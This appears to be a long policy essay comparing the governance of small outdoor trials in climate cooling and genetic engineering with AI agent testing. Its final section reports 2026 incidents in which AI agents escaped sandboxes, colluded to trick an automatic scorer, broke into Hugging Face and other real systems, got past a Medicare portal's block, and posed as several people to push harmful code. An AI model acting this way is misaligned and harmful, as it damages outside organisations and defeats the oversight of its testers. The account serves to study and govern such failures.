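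The team had not told the city. Hiar (2025) obtained more than 400 internal documents from the university for *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*, and they show that the team was selective about whom it informed. By December 2023, it had shared its science plan with colleagues at two federal agencies, according to a draft report for donors. In an unsigned text message that August, before a meeting with museum officials, someone advised the team to "avoid scaring them overly". In November, a communications strategist told the team not to mention Alameda to a visiting reporter from National Public Radio, although the broadcaster says the researchers did discuss it with the reporter.

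The university released a description of the study on 1 April, six days after the spraying began. The *New York Times* and a local newspaper had exclusive access to the run on 2 April, and the *Times* reported that the organisers had kept the details quiet for fear that critics would try to stop them. Alameda's mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, learned about the test from the *Times*. Donors and government scientists who might support the work had learned of it months before the people who had the power to stop it.

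The city ordered a halt. In a statement dated 4 May, it cited a breach of the Hornet's lease and announced an independent health review (City of Alameda, *City responds to questions*, 2024). The review, released on 23 May, found that the spray did not create "a measurable health risk to the surrounding community" (quoted in Las Vegas Sun, 2024, reprinting a *New York Times* report). The consultants saw no danger to wildlife either. City staff suggested that the council consider letting the test resume, with air monitors, limited hours and written confirmation from the regional air and water regulators.

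The council nevertheless unanimously refused the request in June. City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists four concerns: the team had not notified the city or the public, it had not contacted regulators, the health effects needed more analysis, and the spraying was close to the public, especially young people. Better monitoring could have addressed the health concerns, but by then it was too late to give notice. Councillor Malia Vella argued that even considering the request rewarded the team for failing to disclose the test.

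The city could refuse the trial because it was the museum's landlord. That is a strange basis for governing climate research, and the city would not have had it if the team had rented a private pier from a willing owner. The council had no procedure for weighing the scientific value of the work or for hearing from people elsewhere whom cloud brightening might one day help or harm.

### The larger test behind the small one

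Ashcraft also told the council that she wanted to know where the technology was leading. One possible answer is in the team's 2023 research plan, which Hiar found in a funding request to a London-based climate foundation. The plan describes spraying across 3,900 square miles of ocean (about 10,000 square kilometres) if the Alameda test succeeded. At that scale, according to the plan, satellites could easily detect the changes in the clouds.

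In SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda*, Sarah Doherty, who directs the university's programme, categorically denies that the team was working towards such an experiment. She says the plan contained theoretical descriptions from published papers, and that the team's meetings with funders and agencies were about ordinary observations of the atmosphere.

Her defence has some merit. Scientists had discussed tests at sea in print for years, and a paragraph in a funding request does not mean that a ship has been booked. The area also falls within the range for regional tests in the sequence of scales Doherty and colleagues published in 2026, so the idea was hardly secret. But the plan explicitly made the larger test depend on the smaller one, and people in Alameda did not know that. Michael Brune, who lives there and advised one of the programme's donors,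 told Hiar that he had never heard of it.

After the vote, the team stressed that the salt spraying was not cloud brightening and was not designed to alter clouds or the local weather, according to CBS News. That was accurate about the spray on the deck, but the team did not mention why it was building and testing such a sprayer. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, told Hiar that even the large version would be unlikely to alter weather patterns, but he did not think the team had been wise to guard its plans so closely. If he is right about the weather, the team had little reason to hide its plans for the large version.

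### ARIA: oversight before the experiments

Britain returned to outdoor research through ARIA, whose programme funds 22 teams and plans five small outdoor experiments. One, REFLECT, would spray seawater to brighten clouds or the sky. The others would thicken Arctic sea ice, brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, give cloud droplets an electric charge, and expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a balloon's payload, without releasing the dust.

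It is too early to judge how well this arrangement works. In July 2026 POST still wrote that the programme "will support" the five experiments, so it is unclear whether any had started. REFLECT had not. The Week's *Brightening clouds with salt could reduce global warming* describes the project's researchers working in a three-storey cloud chamber to find the best size of salt particle. OKdiario's *The sky could become a climate shield* reports that they will not spray outdoors before 2028, that ARIA has not confirmed a UK site, and that legal and environmental assessments must come first. Other teams had worked on sea ice in Canada and clouds at the reef before ARIA's programme, so any progress there would be weak evidence about the effect of ARIA's rules.

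ARIA's programme avoids the worst of Harvard's timing problem. ARIA appointed about half of its oversight committee early enough for those members to contribute while it chose the projects. Harvard's committee started work after the researchers had already designed the experiment.

The committee's independence is harder to judge. ARIA picked the initial members, and its leadership must approve any new members they recommend. POST describes the arrangement as internal governance. ARIA can stop an experiment by withholding money, and a regulator can stop one that needs its permit. If the committee can only advise, the organisation that wants the research done makes the final decision within the programme, as happened at Harvard. A committee with the power to reject experiments would be a stronger safeguard, even if ARIA still chose its members.

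ARIA also funded three two-day simulations of international negotiations over stratospheric aerosol injection, described in its *Who decides?* (2026). In them, 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties. None of the three groups agreed on a framework. Players representing states used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments in their own countries. A role-play this small cannot predict what diplomats would do, but in 2024 real governments could not agree even on an expert group.

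### CLOUDS: chalk in a sealed chamber

On 17 October 2026 a balloon carrying calcium carbonate, the material Harvard had hoped to release, took off from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna. Students at two universities in the German state of Hesse flew the experiment, called CLOUDS, through BEXUS, a programme that the German and Swedish space agencies run for student experiments.

Unlike the Harvard plan, CLOUDS was designed to keep its particles inside a sealed chamber. REXUS/BEXUS's *Atmospheric Research*, the programme's description from before the flight, describes two parallel light paths, one free of particles and the other passing through the chamber, where the students would disperse the chalk. Instruments would compare the light from the two paths to measure how much light the particles scattered. The "particle release" mentioned in the description is a release into the chamber.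 A press release from the German space agency after the flight, *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026), reports that the teams are analysing their data and gives no sign that the design changed.

CLOUDS was therefore closer to a laboratory test at high altitude than to a small release. It could measure how chalk scatters sunlight in the cold, thin air at 25 to 30 km, but not how a plume spreads or affects ozone. Its flight is no evidence that Sweden would now accept the release Harvard wanted.

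CLOUDS is better compared with the equipment flight planned for 2021, which would also have released nothing. CLOUDS was more directly connected to climate cooling, since its stated aim was to find out whether chalk was suitable for it. Yet it flew from the same area where Harvard had been turned away. Five years had passed, and a student project that is one of eleven on two balloons attracts less attention than a famous university with a release already planned. The programme behind the flight seems to have mattered more than what the balloon carried, though one flight is weak evidence.

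### Did openness attract the opposition?

The table compares the cases. "Outside power to stop" means a body other than the research team that could prevent the trial.

| Trial | Disclosure | Consultation | Outside power to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Announced in advance | Funder wanted more | Funder | Team cancelled the test in 2012 |
| SCoPEx | Public from 2014 | None in Sweden before the planned flight | Harvard; Swedish launch company | Ended in 2024 without a flight |
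| Alameda | Federal form and selected journalists; city not told | None with the city before spraying | City, as landlord | Six days of spraying, then refusal |
| ARIA's five | Plans published | Required before outdoor work | ARIA; regulators | REFLECT not before 2028 |
| CLOUDS | Purpose published | None reported | Space agencies; launch base | Flew in 2026 with enclosed particles |

Bedsworth quotes one of the lead investigators of SCoPEx as concluding from the Swedish episode that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The team had published its plans for years, and opponents used that time to organise against a flight that would have released nothing. By contrast, the 2011 ship experiment over the Pacific, which its researchers presented as cloud physics, went ahead. In her 2025 article, Talati similarly observes that experiments visible to the public have met strong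 pushback while similar efforts advance in less visible settings.

Secrecy may work better than the known cases suggest, because a trial that nobody noticed would not appear in any list of controversies.

Alameda is the strongest evidence on the other side. Staying silent gained the team a few weeks, but the silence then became the main complaint. It also damaged the team's prospects elsewhere. Ten days after the vote, Doherty wrote in a message quoted by Hiar that access to federal aircraft would not happen "any time soon". She has since conceded that the team was too cautious and waited too long to share information with the public.

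Publishing a plan is also different from consulting people about it. Anyone could read about the SCoPEx balloon, but people near the launch site had no chance to influence the experiment before the team had fixed a place and a season. Opponents who are only told about a plan can do nothing except object. In SRM360's article, Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs the Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge, cites cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef and ice thickening in northern Canada as work that has gone ahead with local and Indigenous people taking part. His centre studies how to refreeze sea ice, so he has an interest in the comparison. Those projects also offer something to the people nearby, who may want to keep their reef or their ice, whereas Harvard had no comparable benefit to offer the Sami.

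Those who ran the Harvard oversight accept that researchers may respond by hiding their work. Bedsworth fears this will happen after Sweden and Alameda, and expects it to increase the risk of irresponsible work. She proposes a predictable process shared by all projects, so that a team that announces its plans knows what it must do next and how long that will take. Jinnah adds that researchers need to discuss the wider implications of their work as well as the trial itself. Both were defending a process they had helped design, which has not yet taken an experiment from proposal to flight.

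David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, doubts the premise. He told a think tank in 2025 that if researchers must win large-scale consensus before studying a controversial subject, they will not study such subjects at all. The committee members asked for consultation, which is much less than consensus. But consultation can become a requirement for consensus when nobody has decided beforehand what happens if some people still say no.

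Several bodies could stop each trial, but none could approve one in a way that the others would accept. That gap did more harm in these cases than the lack of an international agreement. EPSRC's panel was satisfied that SPICE was safe, and Alameda's own consultants cleared the salt spray, yet neither finding decided whether the trial went ahead. With a treaty between governments, Alameda's mayor would still not necessarily have been told about the sprayer, nor would the Sami necessarily have accepted chalk in the stratosphere. The American permit for the LOC-NESS trial at sea came closer to what the air trials lacked, because one agency heard the objections and then had the authority to approve the trial.

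## Did genetic engineering wait for rules before its first releases?

Genetic engineers had rules against outdoor trials before anyone was ready to run one. In 1976 the main US funder of biomedical research forbade its grant-holders to release organisms containing recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. The first authorised release of engineered bacteria took place eleven years later. In ocean fertilisation, by contrast, the first experiment came fifteen years before the first international text. Genetic engineering therefore better shows the drawbacks of putting rules first, although its rules were national.

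### The pause of 1974

By the early 1970s biologists could insert DNA from one organism into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The pause, which no government ordered, covered experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would give them DNA from animal viruses.

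In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to end a voluntary moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. Most work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research, issued guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976. According to Quimbee's summary of a later court case, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen*, the guidelines covered research that NIH sponsored, and NIH did not publish its study of their environmental consequences until 1977.

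The pause held partly because it covered only a narrow set of experiments and lasted seven months, with a meeting already planned to review it. Few laboratories had the skills to do those experiments, their members knew one another, and most depended on public grants. There was also hardly any money to be made yet. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until April 1976. Compliance became less reliable as competition grew. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results. Climate cooling already has private investors, so a voluntary pause there would lack one of the conditions that helped in 1974.

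Schäfer and colleagues argue that the case does not apply to climate cooling, because people treated the early risks of genetic engineering as purely technical. *Field tests of solar climate engineering* illustrates how fully the scientists kept control by citing 12 bills for outside regulation that the US Congress failed to pass between 1976 and 1979. The organisers of Asilomar had encouraged people to see the risks as technical by leaving biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda.

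Schäfer and colleagues are mostly right, but even in the 1970s the public did not leave everything to the experts. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, who listened to both sides for months and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Unlike Alameda's council in 2024, it had set up a process that could lead to approval.

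### Ice-minus: three years for a row of potatoes

The 1976 guidelines kept engineered organisms indoors. The first serious attempt to release engineered bacteria outdoors involved *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common species that lives on leaves. It makes a protein that triggers ice formation a few degrees below freezing. Without such a trigger, water on a plant can stay liquid down to about −5°C. Steven Lindow's team at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein and planned to spray the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria on young plants, so that they would occupy the leaves before the ordinary kind arrived.

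By then NIH had replaced its ban with case-by-case exceptions, and in 1983 it approved the trial. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984) describes a plan to treat a row of potatoes in northern California on or about 25 May 1984. NIH had approved two other releases, but technical problems had ended both. All parties agreed that NIH had approved the potato trial without an environmental impact statement or even a shorter assessment, according to the text of the opinion in vLex's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*.

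The court stopped the Berkeley trial nine days before it was due and blocked all similar releases that NIH might approve. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), NIH had changed its rules to permit releases and then approved them ad hoc. In February 1985 an appeal court lifted the block on other releases, but the Berkeley trial still had to wait for a proper environmental review, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The appeal judges objected in particular to how little NIH had written about where the bacteria might spread.

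The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then took charge because it classed frost-preventing bacteria as pesticides. In November 1985 it gave a permit to Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian company that wanted to spray the bacteria on strawberries. Rifkin's group sued again and lost. Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) dates the ruling to 6 March 1986.

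In February 1985, the company's staff had injected the bacteria into fruit trees outdoors on the roof of its Oakland building, without permission. After the press reported this a year later, the EPA suspended the company's permit and fined it. Monterey County, where the company had planned its trial, also passed a temporary ban. A lawsuit under state law then delayed Berkeley's trial in the summer of 1986.

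The company finally sprayed strawberry plants in Brentwood, east of San Francisco, on 24 April 1987, and Berkeley treated its potatoes five days later. Vandals pulled up plants at both sites. The treated potatoes suffered less frost damage than untreated ones, and the researchers found very few of the bacteria outside the plots.

Berkeley's trial ran two years and eleven months late. The court order caused only part of the delay. The change of agency, the rooftop test and local opposition also added time. This was a long delay for an experiment that did no detectable harm, but it had some value because the lawsuit exposed that NIH had approved the release of a living organism without properly examining how far it might travel. A review before the approval would probably have taken months, as the EPA's did for the alkalinity trial off Massachusetts forty years later.

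The rooftop test also shows that a rule can do little about someone who doesn't ask for permission. The EPA could punish the company because the company wanted a permit. Canada had less power over the Haida project before the iron was in the water.

Ice-minus is poor evidence for a slippery slope from field trials to commercial use, because the company never brought the engineered bacteria to market. Engineered crops did go from field trials to farms in the 1990s, but each needed its own approval, and good results can explain their spread as well as momentum can.

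### A gene that spreads by itself

A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that biases its own inheritance. An ordinary genetic change passes to roughly half of an animal's offspring, but with a gene drive the share approaches 100 per cent, as News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains. In a common design, the drive cuts the matching chromosome inherited from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. An insect that inherited only one copy therefore passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

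This matters for small trials because a drive that starts in a few insects can spread through almost the whole population. Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a population that carry the drive. If mating is random, (1 − *p*)² of the insects have two ordinary copies, and only they pass on an ordinary copy. The share carrying the drive in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)². If it starts at 1 per cent, it reaches about 2 per cent after one generation, more than a quarter after five and over 99.9 per cent after ten. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent.

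Real drives would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails and the drive may harm the insects that carry it. Some drives are designed to cause such harm. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, is developing one that leaves female mosquitoes unable to lay eggs. Males carry it to the next generation, and the population shrinks because fewer females can reproduce. News Ghana reports that this worked over about a year in large cages that imitated natural conditions. In December 2025 the researchers published results for a second design, which also produces far more males than females and eliminated caged populations.

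### What governments decided in 2018

Campaigners wanted governments to act before anyone took such an organism outdoors. *Synthetic Biology, Genome Editing and Gene Drives*, by the campaign group ETC Group, asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity to agree to a moratorium on releases when they met in Egypt in November 2018. It also asked them to declare that experimental work should not go ahead until they had agreed on "a global, transparent regulatory framework". It cited as a model their 2000 decision on "terminator" seeds, which grow into plants whose own seeds are sterile. The parties had recommended that governments not approve field tests of those seeds until adequate scientific data could justify them.

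The parties did not adopt the moratorium. The text they did adopt, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, asks governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment only under certain conditions. It expressly includes introductions "for experimental releases and research and development purposes", so a small trial gets no exemption. The conditions are:

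- scientifically sound risk assessments, case by case,
- measures to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate, and
- where appropriate, the prior consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

Consent has to be "sought or obtained", in accordance with national circumstances and law. On a literal reading, a government that asked a village for consent and was refused would have met the condition. The parties also did not require neighbouring countries to agree, although mosquitoes cross borders. Like the 2010 text on geoengineering, this one is not legally binding.

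Critics and supporters of gene drives have both claimed the UN decision on them as a win. Jim Thomas of ETC Group said it let local communities "step on the brakes", according to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), which represents supporters of the work, calls the same text "cautious but supportive" and thinks another expert assessment would duplicate existing ones. Guy Kastler of the peasant movement La Via Campesina complained that the UN should have decided on a clear moratorium, as Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported. His implied reading, that the decision is not a clear moratorium, is closest to the text, because the parties set conditions for a release and left each government to judge whether a trial meets them.

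They have since added detail but no new veto. In 2024 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol, the Convention on Biological Diversity's treaty on living modified organisms, welcomed guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The convention describes this guidance as voluntary.

### Two releases in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria planned to reach gene drives in stages, starting with modified mosquitoes that did not carry one. On 1 July 2019 it released sterile males in the village of Bana, in western Burkina Faso, after the national authorities authorised the release and the village agreed to it. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* calls this the continent's first release of such insects. The researchers marked the mosquitoes with coloured powder and recaptured some of them. They found that the modified males were less fit than unmodified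 ones and travelled less far, which they could not have learned from caged mosquitoes.

The next strain was fertile and produced mostly male offspring, but its modification was inherited in the ordinary way. In Gavi's *Genetically modified mosquitoes and malaria in Africa*, a Target Malaria scientist says these insects would not affect malaria and calls the trial a learning step. The 2018 conditions did not apply to them because they carried no gene drive, but the project met similar ones. Target Malaria (2025) lists a biosafety permit of 11 July 2025, a favourable environmental decision four days later, ethics committee approval and agreement from the communities at the field sites.

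The team made one small release, on 11 August 2025. A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend all activities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had terminated the project. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that officials had sealed the buildings containing modified mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples.

Explanations for the reversal differ. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *Science* that a disinformation campaign preceded a government raid, and that the government cited a lack of public support. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* lists biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty among the other stated reasons. Opponents also had objections that don't depend on false claims. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology,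 wants a moratorium because removing mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment.

The biosafety agency that issued the July permit works under the technical supervision of the same ministry that ended the project six weeks later. The villages could refuse the release on their land, but their consent could not keep it going when the national government changed its mind. Researchers who complete every required step can still lose permission. It is hard to see how an international agreement would have prevented this unless it took away a country's right to stop a trial on its own territory, and few governments would sign such an agreement.

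By November 2026 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. UA.News reports that Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Uganda's Virus Research Institute is studying a male-producing mosquito strain indoors. In May, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss regulation.

Governments are still negotiating internationally over synthetic biology. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology and rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. In August 2026 the parties to the biodiversity convention still disagreed on much of a new draft decision, as the campaign group Third World Network complained.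 The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) confirms that the parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment in October.

### When a small trial may not stay small

A living organism can multiply after a trial ends, as could an AI agent able to copy itself, whereas a kilogram of chalk released into the stratosphere cannot increase, even if researchers misjudge its effects.

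Whether a small release stays small depends on how many surviving offspring each individual leaves on average. The released population dies out if that average stays below one and grows if it stays above one, however few individuals the researchers started with. Sterile males leave no offspring. Ice-minus bacteria could multiply, but they had to compete with established relatives, and strains without the ice protein already occurred naturally, so they were unlikely to take over. A gene drive can become more common even while it harms its carriers.

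The number of insects released is a poor measure of a gene-drive trial's size. A hundred mosquitoes in an open field might be enough to start full deployment, and the researchers could not rely on being able to stop it. Earlier stages with sterile and fertile strains reduce some of the uncertainty by showing how far the insects fly and how long they live, but they can't show how a drive spreads through a wild population. An island site would slow any escape, though boats and wind can carry mosquitoes. Some researchers are designing drives that should fade after a limited number of generations. Such a drive could make small trials possible again, but someone would first have to show that it fades as planned.

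The case for prior agreement is stronger here than for a balloon carrying chalk, because a self-spreading organism may not stay in the country that permitted its release, and neighbours would bear the consequences of a decision they had no part in. The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, already requires governments to notify neighbours if a modified organism they release may cross a border. But it leaves the decision to the country where the release would take place.

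Waiting also risks more harm. UA.News cites World Health Organization figures of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, most of them in Africa. Nobody knows what share of those deaths a gene drive could prevent, but if a rule let countries without malaria block a trial, people in countries with malaria would bear the consequences. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves and make the final decision. He also asks who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun.

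Burkina Faso could end its trial within days because the insects carried no gene drive and most of the project was inside buildings that officials could seal. If the insects released on 11 August had carried a working drive, an order on 18 August might have come too late.

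## When does an AI system's contact with the world count as a trial?

Supporters and opponents agreed that the Harvard balloon flight and the Berkeley potato plot were trials. With AI agents, it is often unclear whether contact with the world counts as a trial. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute tried to break into outsiders' computer systems, and sometimes succeeded. None of the testers had planned this, and some had believed their agents could not reach the internet.

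### Why software does not stay small

A developer with enough computers can start a thousand more copies of an agent within minutes, whereas a team that wants to release twice as much chalk has to buy it and fly it up. A small trial of an agent therefore shows less than it seems to, because failures too rare to appear in it may become common in general use.

A small trial can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. If each run goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Anthropic's rate, a trial of 100 runs would have a 0.4 per cent chance of showing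 a failure, and researchers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A million customers using the agent once each would produce about 43 failures.

The arithmetic applies to any rare failure, but the rate in ordinary use could be very different. These runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and four of the six came from the same exercise.

It is also hard to say where an AI trial ends. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the agent to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent got around restrictions on outside access and also submitted its method to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and several later record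 entries credited it, including one from an Anthropic model that another company was testing. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

Limited release gradually becomes general use. A developer may give an agent first to its own staff, then to a few hundred outside testers, then to some paying customers and eventually to everyone. The agent is much the same at each step. Users want work done while the developer is still learning how the agent fails, so each step is partly a trial and partly deployment. An AI release has no end point comparable to the ship's return home in an iron experiment.

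### Gradual release as a way of learning

Developers defend this sequence as the safest way to learn. OpenAI argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use, and that the gap matters more for agents that work for hours or days, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. Since no fixed set of tests will catch every such failure, the developer should give a few people access, watch closely and pause when something goes wrong. It can then turn each failure into a new test before letting more people in.

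OpenAI had some evidence for this. It had given staff limited access to a long-running model and seen behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that could halt a session. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

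This resembles the proposal by Long and colleagues that rules and experiments should develop together, except that here the developer writes the rules, runs the trial and decides whether it went well. The replay also covered only a few cases. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators linked its agents to a break-in at another company. OpenAI had been monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in began.

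The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that a society experiments on itself when it adopts a technology with which it has little practical experience, whether or not anyone calls it an experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts the ethics of medical research to such cases. Individual informed consent rarely works, because one person's refusal cannot keep a shared technology out of their surroundings. He instead proposes 16 conditions, which can be used to judge a gradual release. Among them, there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the people in charge should monitor effects, contain risks, scale up deliberately and be able to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also approve it.

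Gradual release can do well on the conditions about learning, but it does badly on those about the people exposed, especially people who never chose the product. A customer accepts terms of service, and an employer can tell staff that a tool is experimental, but the owner of a website that an agent visits has accepted nothing. Developers can reply that anyone who puts a page on the public internet expects visitors, including automated ones such as search engines, and that nobody could ask every owner. That argument is reasonable for reading a public page, but it doesn't justify getting past a block, as agents did in several of the 2026 cases.

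Developers can also argue that the realistic alternative is sudden release, which would expose more people to failures that nobody has studied. This is a good argument for gradual release, but it doesn't show who should approve each step.

### What the testers meant to contain

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, exchanged messages and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied to a public page.

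*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in transcripts of the agents' work. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but the agreed scope left out how far the break-in went and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

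Anthropic also meant to seal its tests, and told Claude that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. In one exercise, Claude was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and this gave it access to a security firm's systems. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 outside systems and broke into one company's application. OpenAI has disclosed a similar case at Irregular, which it also attributes to a misconfigured connection.

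The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, intended its agents to have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, using seven models with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most were part of one agent's attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. The agent posed as several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

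In the Australian case, OpenAI was testing an agent on an ordinary research task, looking up public spending on medicines. In June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless called the breach "obviously unacceptable", because the portal had blocked the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the block.

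### Intended trials and escaped tests

AISI had decided to connect its agents to the internet, and OpenAI had sent an agent onto the internet to look things up. Both were intended trials that went beyond their limits. The attack on Hugging Face was an escaped test, because OpenAI had decided that those agents should stay inside the test environment.

Anthropic's runs are harder to classify. Its agents used a connection that the company believed was closed, so they did not break out. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the Irregular test environments had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. If so, one partner may have been running an intended trial while the other thought the test was sealed.

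A requirement to get permission before a real-world trial would have applied to AISI, which knew that it was giving its agents internet access. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not think it was running a real-world trial and would have had no reason to apply. For escaped tests, the useful rules are those for laboratories, such as the graded precautions that followed Asilomar. A coalition of US state attorneys general similarly demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

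The usual practice in AI testing has been close to the opposite of Asilomar's. Testers remove the safeguards a public product would have, to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI later found that its production set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. It also concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

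Once an organisation has evidence that its sandbox leaks, any further test runs are closer to an unapproved real-world trial than to an innocent accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. One team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. After agents caused an outage in early July, other staff made repairs and restarted the tests without understanding the wider problem.

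### Who found out, and when

The dates below come from the testers' own reports and, for Medicare, mainly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Case | Start of contact | Discovery by the tester | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
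| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, although The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. By contrast, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected its agents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had sent that email to an inbox for security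 tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours.

Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts before speaking to the people affected, and that it has since learned to notify them even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours.

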